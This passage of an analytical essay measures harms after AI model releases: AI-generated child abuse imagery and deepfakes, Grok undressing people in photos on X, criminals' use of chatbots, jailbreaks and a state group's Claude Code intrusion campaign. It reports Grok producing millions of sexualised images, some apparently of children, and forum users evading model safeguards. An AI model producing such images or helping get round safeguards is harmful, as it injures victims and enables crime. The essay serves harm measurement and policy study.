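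The last part of the lag is the least reliable. The main US hotline started counting reports involving generative AI in January 2023, and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) began monitoring AI images at about the same time. Even if the first abusive image appeared in the week of the release, these records could not have included it until five months later.

### A version with less pornography in its training data

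Stability AI's next release, Stable Diffusion 2.0, is a better comparison than DALL-E 2 because it came from the same developer and also had open weights. For this version, released in November 2022, the company filtered adult content out of the training data. Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual derivatives on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models adapted to make sexual content, and gave the ratio of sexual derivatives to others. Dividing the number of sexual derivatives by this ratio gives the approximate number of others.

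| Version | Sexual derivatives | Ratio | Other derivatives, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Version 1.x has about 200 times as many sexual derivatives as version 2.x, but this gap probably overstates the effect of filtering. Version 1.x also has about 80 times as many derivatives of other kinds, because few people adapted version 2.x for anything. Only a factor of about two and a half reflects a different mix of uses.

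The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who disliked version 2.0 because it was bad at sexual content, including one who said people had abandoned it for that reason. Others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. If people kept using the old version instead, Stability AI kept its second model largely out of the abuse but did not necessarily reduce the abuse. Filtering version 1.0 might have reduced the abuse much more, because users had no comparable open-weight model to go back to.

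SDXL adds less evidence than it seems to. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that Stability AI resumed training on sexual images, though the company's technical report doesn't discuss this. Their inference is based partly on how people used the model, so that use can't also serve as independent evidence of the change's effects.

### How Kamachee and colleagues counted video models

In the main part of their study, first published in December 2025 and since revised, Kamachee and colleagues examine whether this history is repeating with open-weight video models. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month to 8 October 2025, and found ten model families.

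They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for places where they could count sexual use. Most didn't show the number of search results, so they chose Civitai, an archive of Civitai models, and three general and three adult communities on Reddit. Others can repeat these counts, but they leave out nearly all the private groups and nudify services where much of the abuse probably happens.

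The study counted search results for each model's name. For legal and ethical reasons, it did not look for images of abuse. It assumed that a model popular for sexual content in general is also popular for sexual images of real people. This assumption is reasonable for a rough ranking, but it could be wrong if, for example, one model is better at copying a particular face.

A model's share ratio is its share of the results in the adult Reddit communities divided by its share in the general ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model was equally prominent in both. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40.08% of the adult results and 15.79% of the general results, so its ratio is 2.54. The table gives the ratios for the four families that Kamachee and colleagues describe as disproportionately used for sexual content, and for two others.

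| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | No data |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No data |

Only Wan is above 1 in every column. The other three models are each above 1 in just one column, and LTX-Video ranges from 0.04 to 2.33, so the evidence that people favour them for sexual content is weak. Some of the Reddit results may not be about the models, because "cosmos" and "mochi" are ordinary words. A search for "cosmos" in an AI art community could well return pictures of space.

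Wan's result also depends on the measure. Wan accounts for 94% of the adult videos on Civitai, but also for 91% of the others, so its lead in adult videos mostly reflects its popularity. (The ratio of these shares can't show much in a case like this, because a model with 91% of ordinary videos would score only 1.10 even if it had made every adult one.) The 94% still matters for estimating total harm, since a popular model can do a lot of damage without being unusually suited to abuse.

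### Do release choices explain the pattern?

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers foreseeably contribute to avoidable harm if they train a capable video model without effective filtering, add too few safeguards and then release the weights. One objection is that the models people misuse differ from the others in many ways, including picture quality, running costs and how easily users can adapt them. The share ratios also can't isolate the effect of open weights, because all ten models have them.

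The ratios also don't match the precautions that developers report. Alibaba reports in one sentence, without details, that it filtered Wan's training data, yet Wan has the most consistent association with sexual content. The developer of Mochi 1 reports no precautions, but the model has some of the lowest ratios. Cosmos is more consistent with the argument that precautions work, since its developer describes testing it for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten developers for more information and got one brief reply, so they can't tell from the reports which developers took effective precautions.

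The word "foreseeably" is easier to defend. By 2025 any developer of a video model could have known what happened after Stable Diffusion, and a developer can foresee a harm even if its release isn't the only thing that made the harm possible. Foreseeability doesn't establish how much harm a more careful release would have prevented.

One reason for doubt is that offenders can keep using the models already in circulation. Kamachee and colleagues respond that obstacles still deter casual users, many of them teenagers with little technical skill. They cite piracy research in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. This supports the idea that obstacles deter casual users, but someone making sexual images of a classmate may respond differently from someone who wants a free film.

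In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The ban must have inconvenienced some offenders, but the study can't show whether it reduced abuse because it has no count of new images before and after the ban.

### The US hotline's 1.5 million reports

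The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the hotline where US online companies must report child sexual abuse material they find. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Part of the first rise, which was about fourteen-fold, is probably real. But NCMEC did not add an option to mark files as AI-generated until October 2023, so companies had no standard way to flag them for most of the first year. The totals also include text, such as guides to grooming children, and do not show which models were used.

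The second rise is mostly an artefact. NCMEC gives a breakdown for 2025 in *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon's AI division, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise processing abuse files with AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
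| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but not enough information to say how | Over 133,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that Amazon's reports came from checks of its training data. Amazon was looking for abuse material to remove before training its models. The company told Engadget that it knew of no case in which its models had generated such material (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). Amazon's reports account for about three-quarters of the increase between 2024 and 2025, but they provide no evidence of what people did with any model after release.

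Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, points out that news coverage in July 2025 presented 485,000 reports from the first half of the year as a flood of AI-generated images. It came out only months later that Amazon had made 380,000 of them, or 78%, after software matched files in its training data to known abuse material. Amazon had also set the software to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files may not have been abuse material. The hotline's form had one box for "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for very different reasons.

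Excluding Amazon, the 2025 total is roughly 330,000 to 400,000, depending on whether one adds up the categories or subtracts Amazon from the rounded total. This is five or six times the 2024 total of 67,000, and the true growth could be larger if the 2024 total includes some of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division made that year. NCMEC counts 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse material. But nearly 80% of those reports are in the category of altered or processed files, and only about 7,000 describe users who had generated or possessed the material.

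Companies also miss many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had labelled just over 11,000.

### From 13 videos to 3,440

In January 2026 the IWF reported a 26,362% rise in AI videos of child sexual abuse, based on the 13 videos its analysts found in 2024 and the 3,440 they found in 2025 (*AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026). The calculation is correct, but the percentage depends heavily on the small 2024 count. If analysts had found 26 videos that year, the rise would have been about 13,100%.

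Other ways of counting the same year give much smaller increases.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| AI still images | About 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports that contained such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

The 14% comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), which also slightly revised the number of videos. The number of still images for 2025 comes from IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and the 2024 totals were calculated from the percentages. The number of reports comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

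Offenders most likely moved from pictures to video as video models improved. Three thousand videos are far too many to be due to chance, and the timing fits the spread of open-weight video models in 2025. But the IWF's published totals don't identify the models, and a few prolific offenders can have a large effect on the totals because each report may contain dozens of files.

The recorded fall in still images may be partly due to AI images becoming harder to recognise. IWF analysts used to recognise many AI pictures by their polished look, but in 2025 they found that some had become grainy and ordinary, like real photographs. A better image model can therefore lower the recorded count.

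The fall in still images reversed in 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. (The IWF's annual data give 4,586, which would make the rise 38%.) Since the 2026 figure covers only six months, the monthly rate was nearly three times that of 2025. An analyst who looked only at still images would have found a decline in 2025 and a surge in 2026, and might have looked for a model released around New Year to explain the change.

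Victims' reports are a partial check because they don't depend on analysts recognising an image. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them, against 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, but these reports are also rising.

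### Grok and eleven days on X

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X. Users can reply to a photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posts the result publicly. Investigators therefore didn't need a watermark or xAI's logs to establish which product had made the images.

Kamachee and colleagues had checked Reddit results for Grok's video generator in November 2025. They found 0.58 adult results for every general one, which they describe as substantially lower than Wan's 1.39. These appear to be ratios of raw results rather than of shares. On the same scale, the ten open-weight models together come to about 0.55, so Grok was roughly average. The ratio gave no indication of what would happen a month later through a different Grok feature, photo editing.

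X offered users the new editing feature on 29 December, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reports 311,762 Grok images on X in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

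Those are counts of all images, so the fourteen-fold rise is in exposure. Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual.

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | From 29 December, 11 days |
| All Grok images | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Sexualised images | At least 1.8 million (41%) | About 3 million (65%) |
| Who the images showed | Women | Women, men and children |

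The New York Times (2026) describes its figure as conservative. The Center used a broad definition that included people in underwear or swimwear, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* notes. The Center had an AI model classify a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised, of which 101 probably showed children. Scaled up to 4.6 million images, that gives an estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children, with a sampling error range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

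Neither group reported what share of images were sexualised in the days before the surge. But even if all 311,762 earlier images had been, the conservative figure of 1.8 million would be nearly six times as many.

The number of victims is much less certain. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* mentions that the Center did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or determine who had consented. The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual in *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), although some users, like Musk, had asked for pictures of themselves.

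It is harder to say how much of the surge came from the feature and how much from Musk's publicity. Subtracting the newspaper's total from the Center's leaves roughly 60,000 to 110,000 images a day for 29 and 30 December, compared with about 490,000 a day afterwards. The two groups collected their data separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that use was already rising before Musk's posts and then increased several-fold. Grok had also undressed women on request earlier in 2025, according to press reports that Kamachee and colleagues cite. The update made an existing abuse much easier, and Musk's posts publicized it to millions of people.

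The lag was a few days at most. Grok already had an enormous audience, and its users needed no software or skill, whereas people who abused Stable Diffusion first needed tools and communities. A hosted model can evidently lead to mass abuse faster than an open-weight one if its safeguards are weak and it is part of a popular product.

X could also restrict the feature after release, which Stability AI could not do with its model. X limited it to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and The Independent reports further technical limits on undressing people from 14 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says that the separate Grok app reportedly kept undressing people after that. The two independent estimates end at about the time of the first restriction, so they measure the surge but not the effect of the restrictions. A later summary of the coverage, *Millions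 of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026), says only that the increase slowed and did not stop entirely.

Some of the people X blocked may have switched to other tools. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem on X extends well beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, was studying such posts until X blocked its research. A count of sexualised images from all tools in the weeks after 14 January would show how many users switched, and X is best placed to produce one.

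## Cybercrime after successive language models

Image models gave many people an ability they had never had before, but fraudsters and hackers already had cheap, working tools when ChatGPT came out. A new language model changes what they do only if it improves on those tools. Forum discussions suggest that language models had made little difference to most of them by the end of 2025. Company logs and records of software flaws suggest a larger change among more skilled attackers.

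### What criminals discussed as new models came out

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels to find out how criminals were adopting AI. Using search terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", they found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Many of these threads are unrelated to AI because the search terms also included "model".

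Software then grouped threads with similar content into 122 topics, and the researchers picked out 11 about AI. They compared the number of new threads in these topics with the release dates of well-known models.

| Topic | When discussion changed |
|---|---|
| Quality of chatbot text, automated articles, detection of AI text, AI search | After ChatGPT, and around the first Llama, Google's Bard and Claude 2 |
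| Resale of OpenAI credits; jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) | A few months later |
| Image generation | Steady, apart from a small burst around Gemini 1.5 |
| Coding assistants | Rose later in the period |
| Loss of jobs to AI | Rose sharply around Claude 4 and GPT-5, in 2025 |

These timings are only a rough guide. The AI topics never had more than 100 new threads in a month, and the software needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it could easily miss a new subject. On six boards devoted to AI, it left 43.7% of the threads without a topic. There were also so many releases in 2025 that a rise in almost any month would have coincided with one.

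A fall in discussion is even harder to interpret. Threads about automated articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues interpret as a sign of success, since people stop asking for help once a method works. Threads about "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that sellers advertise for crime, also peaked early and then declined, but Hughes and colleagues interpret that decline as a sign of failure.

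The researchers also read 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 others. Without this reading, the counts couldn't support both conclusions. Users had shared methods that worked for producing automated articles. When discussing dark AI, they mostly asked for free access or complained about the results. The apparent developers of one dark AI product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

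Forum users had adopted AI mainly for spam websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and some kinds of fraud. One romance scammer described answering victims in a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on a deepfake video call. People who could already program said chatbots saved them time, while beginners got code they couldn't fix. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new security flaw.

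### Why adoption was slow

Hughes and colleagues attribute the slow uptake mainly to how cybercrime works as a business. Since the 2000s it has become a service industry, in which beginners can rent an attack on a website or download someone else's script. A chatbot that writes a mediocre version of the same script saves them very little.

Most criminal businesses are also limited by work other than programming, such as finding victims or customers, keeping servers running, avoiding bans and turning the proceeds into money they can spend. If a fraudster spends 10% of the week on code and a chatbot halves that, the gain is 5% of a week, which one frozen bank account could easily cancel out.

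When AI increases output, the extra output can reduce what each item earns. Owners of spam websites used chatbots to write more pages partly because Google's AI summaries had cut their traffic. Romance scammers complained that potential victims now talked to chatbots instead, or had grown suspicious of automated messages. Some scammers went back to having fewer, more personal conversations.

Safeguards slowed adoption too. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models usually worked for a week or less. Many turned to open-weight models, where jailbreaks keep working, but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards limit large-scale misuse by adding cost and inconvenience, even though determined people get around them. This conclusion is convincing for the beginners on these forums, but the forums provide little evidence about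 government hackers.

The researchers saw no market for AI agents that run the logistics of cybercrime, and they argue that a useful agent would have produced one, because forum users usually sell whatever works. This is a weaker part of their argument, because they also report that when users asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, others told them to use the AI companies' own products. A criminal with a Claude subscription may have no reason to buy an agent on a forum. Successful users also have good reason to keep quiet, as one forum member pointed out.

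The clearest change in practice came in 2026. Hughes and colleagues added threads up to 10 July and found that forum users had begun using Claude widely for programming in January, after several updates to the model. Ordinary software companies did the same around then. The forum users mostly wrote general-purpose code for their illegal businesses rather than new hacking tools.

It isn't clear that this made them richer. They reported falling prices for software services, and they commonly started threads to announce a finished AI-assisted project and complain that it made no money. Better models probably changed how these people write code, but the threads don't show that victims suffered more as a result.

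### A 20-fold rise on Dread

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied fraud on Dread, a large English-language forum on the Tor anonymity network. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. A search for 32 AI-related terms matched 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30% of the total.

Of these matches, 92.5% came after ChatGPT's release, although the months after it make up only 38% of the period. The researchers calculate that the rate rose about 20-fold, from 1.4 matches a month to 29.1. They divided the later total by 35 months, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months, which would make the rise about 19-fold.

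The search terms are a bigger problem. They include ChatGPT, FraudGPT and other names that nobody could have used before the products existed, so some of the rise was inevitable. "ChatGPT" alone accounts for 375 matches. Removing every post and comment that contains it would leave at least 644 from after the release, a monthly rate still about 12 times the earlier one.

That figure still includes other new product names. A fairer test would use only terms that people knew before 2022, such as "deepfake", which has 218 matches, but the study doesn't break those matches down by date. It also reports mentions per month rather than per post. If the number of posts doubled after the release, mentions per post would have risen only about ten-fold.

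The mentions were very unevenly spread across the different stages of fraud.

| Subject of the communities | Mentions before ChatGPT | Mentions after | Share of all content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 14 | 668 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 6 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 58 | 228 | 0.17% |
| Fake identity documents | 5 | 25 | 0.18% |
| Exploiting banks | 0 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |

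The first mention in the banking community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues treat these delays as a preliminary estimate of how long a new technology takes to move from discussion to use in fraud. One community had only three mentions and the other five, so the dates could easily be due to chance.

The low totals are more informative than the dates. If these two communities had mentioned AI as often as the communities about fraud methods did, they would have had about 11 and 19 mentions. People who launder money may have less use for a chatbot, or may discuss using one somewhere more private.

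Both forum studies measure what people say, which is only loosely related to how much harm they do. Posts about AI attracted no more comments than other posts in the hacking community, but twice as many in the stolen-card communities, where AI was a rarer subject. Sundriyal and colleagues attribute this to novelty. If so, forum members' interest in AI may fade just as they start using it routinely.

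Victim complaints are a closer measure of harm than forum activity. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures showing more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million. Losses can therefore be large even when adoption on forums is slow, but one year's total can't show whether a particular model made fraud worse.

### Government hackers and company logs

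The best-known attack with a language model is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and reported that November. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. Such a group has no need to ask for help on a public forum.

Hughes and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's account, the attackers used the AI to coordinate common open-source tools on a larger scale, not to invent new techniques. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests such attempts often fail. The case is strong evidence that government hackers had started using coding agents by late 2025, but weaker evidence of how much the agents helped, because a state-sponsored group would probably have attacked some of the same targets anyway, with more staff or more time.

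Hughes and colleagues also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. This is a reason to be cautious about claims of scale, but less so about whether the attack took place, because Anthropic could see the requests in its own logs.

OpenAI's later reports include cases that fit the forum evidence more closely. The Cambodian romance scammers, for example, used ChatGPT for the kind of routine work that Hughes and colleagues expect criminals to use AI for.

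*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that hackers are getting better at using AI to examine a software update, work out which flaw it fixes and attack organisations that haven't installed it. A Google analyst quoted in the article called this only a possible explanation for the rise in attacks on known flaws.

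### Twice as many known flaws

Software companies and researchers register newly discovered security flaws in a public catalogue. They added more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). The security company VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. It also says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

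That steady share offers limited reassurance, because the number of exploited flaws still rises with the total. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, they exploit 700 out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000.

Several counts are available, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Measure | Earlier figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws, counted by the website CVE.ICU | 48,150 in 2025 | 97,664 by 14 November |
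| New flaws per month, counted by Google | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited, counted by Google | 127 in 2025 | 141 from January to August |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation, from VulnCheck | 120 days | 80 days in the first half of the year |

Google's count is the best evidence that exploitation increased. It averages 10.6 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 17.6 a month in 2026, a rise of about two-thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google put the growth at almost 100%, presumably based on a different comparison.

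VulnCheck's figures are harder to reconcile. Miravi's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives its 2025 total as 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000, or about 1%. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports nearly 500 for the first half of 2026. At that pace, the total would be fewer than 900 by mid-November, not 1,400. Exploitation may have accelerated in the autumn, or the counts may treat flaws from earlier years differently. Late reports may also have raised the 2025 share from 1% to nearer 1.4%.

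Late reports affect the 2026 share too. If half of exploited flaws are first reported as exploited more than 80 days after publication, the record in mid-November might still have been missing about half of the late-August flaws that attackers will eventually exploit. The most recent months also have the most new flaws, so a share that looks steady in November could turn out to have risen.

The shorter time to exploitation is consistent with attackers using AI to work faster. It could also result from better detection, or from the surge itself, which has raised the proportion of recent flaws among those available to attack.

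Counts of published attack code are an even less reliable guide. Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's team had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, already 87% of the total for 2025. But AI-written fakes had become common for prominent flaws, and the most common reason for rejecting a submission was that it contained no attack code.

For now, most of the extra discoveries seem to benefit defenders. Poireault reports that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws found with AI. Each discovery still creates some risk, because the update that fixes a flaw can also help attackers find it. A model that only defenders use can therefore lead to an attack by someone who never had access to the model.

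### Did Mythos cause the surge?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, is an obvious candidate for a model that could have affected cybercrime. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates the ability to find a flaw from the ability to write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw.

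There is strong evidence that models have improved at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal because they relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

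The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps. In one simulation, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

It is less clear that Mythos was much better than older models at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted serious flaws in the software of 21 organisations, and the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The timing closely fits Mythos, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so spending on the search rose at the same time. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

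Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides a small test of this. Other AI tools had already examined its code when Mythos searched it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one, so this result can't settle the matter. A better test would give Mythos and an older model equal budgets to search the same set of less familiar programs.

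Mythos also can't explain the start of the increase. Google counted 5,045 new flaws in January, three months before the preview, while CVE.ICU's count for 2025 averaged about 4,000 a month. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 flaws by 9 November, less than 0.5% of the year's total. That figure probably understates the model's contribution, since partners may register flaws they find with Mythos under their own names. Still, most of the surge seems to come from many people using a variety of models.

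Epoch AI mentions one argument against worrying about Mythos, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of benchmarks and its release caused no catastrophe. GPT-5.5 is a useful comparison because ordinary criminals could use it from April but couldn't use Mythos. But attacks could have risen by a smaller amount without causing a catastrophe. Google's total of 141 exploited flaws is a single count for eight months, so we can't tell from it whether the pace changed after the release of GPT-5.5 in April or of Claude Fable 5, the public model of the same class as Mythos, in June.

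### Different attackers in different months

The forum studies suggest that little has changed, while the logs and flaw records suggest a lot has. All three can be right because they cover different people and periods.

| Record | Whose activity it covers | Latest data | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive used by Hughes and colleagues | People who post on open forums | 10 July 2026 | Closed groups, governments and people who keep quiet |
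| Dread | English-speaking fraudsters in nine communities | January 2026 | The same, and most activity outside fraud |
| Company logs | Customers whose misuse the company noticed | Varies by report | Other companies' models and privately run ones |
| Flaw records | Anyone known to have exploited a catalogued flaw | August 2026 (Google), November 2026 (VulnCheck) | Most scams, and which model the attacker used |

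A government team of a few dozen people could use AI to attack ten times as many organisations without adding any posts to a forum. Thousands of romance scammers could switch to chatbots without exploiting any software flaw, so complaints to the police might rise while VulnCheck's figures stayed the same.

The Dread data end before Mythos Preview existed, and the larger archive ends a month after the release of Fable 5. Hughes and colleagues report no major disruption of hacking by mid-2026, but this doesn't rule out an effect of Fable 5 on ordinary criminals later in the summer. The 2026 update suggests that forum users do adopt new coding models, so they may benefit from a much better one with less delay than in 2023.

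Prices could help detect such a change. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what forum sellers charge for AI-made nude images, which one seller offered in 2023 for a dollar each, as a measure of how well safeguards work. Researchers could also track forum prices for exploits, which should fall if models such as Fable 5 make exploits much easier to write. Lower demand would reduce prices too, so researchers would also need to count the number of exploits for sale.

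## Forecasting harm from the next release

A safety team preparing a release has to estimate the harm before forum posts and flaw records accumulate. It usually does this by assuming that the new model will resemble earlier ones and then adjusting for the differences.

Suppose people generated 30 million hours of speech with earlier voice models, and a database recorded six frauds linked to those models. That is 0.2 recorded frauds per million hours. If the developer expects people to generate 5 million hours with the new model in its first year, the forecast is 0.2 × 5 = 1 recorded fraud. The actual number could be zero or several. If frauds occur independently, the chance of at least one recorded fraud is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. If use is twice as high as expected, the chance is 1 − e⁻², or 86%.

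This forecast reuses an old estimate of harm per use, but a better voice model may well change how much harm each use causes. Estimating how soon the first fraud will occur also requires knowing how long it took to occur after earlier releases.

### Releases that no harm followed

To estimate how long after a release harm occurs, an analyst should start from a list of releases and look up what followed each one. A list of known harms leaves out every release that no harm followed, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that all releases lead to harm and that only the timing varies.

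Some of those releases will be recent, and a model that has caused no recorded harm in its first four months may still cause harm later. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They handle it with survival analysis, which counts each patient for the time they were observed.

In an invented example of ten releases, four have a first recorded harm, at months 1, 3, 6 and 12. The other six have none when observation ends, at months 4, 4, 8, 8, 18 and 18. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard form of survival analysis, estimates the chance of getting past each month in which a harm was recorded, using only the releases still under observation and free of recorded harm until then. It then multiplies these chances together.

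| Month | Releases still observed and free of harm | First harms that month | Chance of getting past it | Chance of no recorded harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 67% |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 44% |

The estimated chance of a recorded harm within a year is therefore 100% − 44% = 56%. Dividing four harms by ten releases gives 40%, which is too low because it treats the four releases observed for only 4 or 8 months as if they had gone a full year without a recorded harm. Leaving those four out gives four harms in six releases, or 67%, which is too high because it ignores the months they did go without one.

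Looking only at the known harms also makes the typical lag seem too short. The median lag among the four harms is 4.5 months, but the survival estimate reaches 50% only at month 12. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few releases. The 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from about 23% to 92%.

The method assumes that releases with short follow-up are otherwise like the rest, but they are the newest models, which are often more capable and have more users. Harms are also recorded late. One that occurs in the first week after a release has only about an even chance of appearing in the record by month 4. A forecast of when harm will occur, rather than when a database will record it, has to allow for this delay.

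A forecast depends as much on which past releases it uses as on the calculation. Mass abuse took days to appear with Grok's photo editor and months with Stable Diffusion, so an average of the two would be a poor forecast for either kind of release.

### Thirty releases without a disaster

For the worst harms, such as an engineered epidemic, there may be no past events. Suppose 30 comparable releases have led to no disaster. The table shows how likely that would be at several possible levels of risk.

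| True chance of disaster per release | Chance of none in 30 releases | Chance of at least one in the next ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 10% |
| 3% | 40% | 26% |
| 10% | 4% | 65% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 89% |

The clean record makes a 20% risk very hard to believe, but it is consistent with a risk of 3%, or even one close to 10%. The usual 95% upper limit is 9.5%, the risk at which 30 releases would all be clean 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of releases approximates this limit.

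Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 clean releases. In early 2026, companies released about seven of the models in Epoch AI's index each month. At that pace, 300 releases would take more than three years, and by then the early models would no longer be comparable with the new ones. A single clean release, such as GPT-5.5's, is very weak evidence because it leaves the upper limit at 95%.

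The calculation also assumes that the releases are independent. If all 30 models lacked the same dangerous ability, we could infer little from their clean record about the first model to have it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

When the record is this uninformative, researchers can instead test whether a model helps people with a step towards the disaster. They can run a trial before anyone is harmed, and random assignment provides the comparison group that incident data lack.

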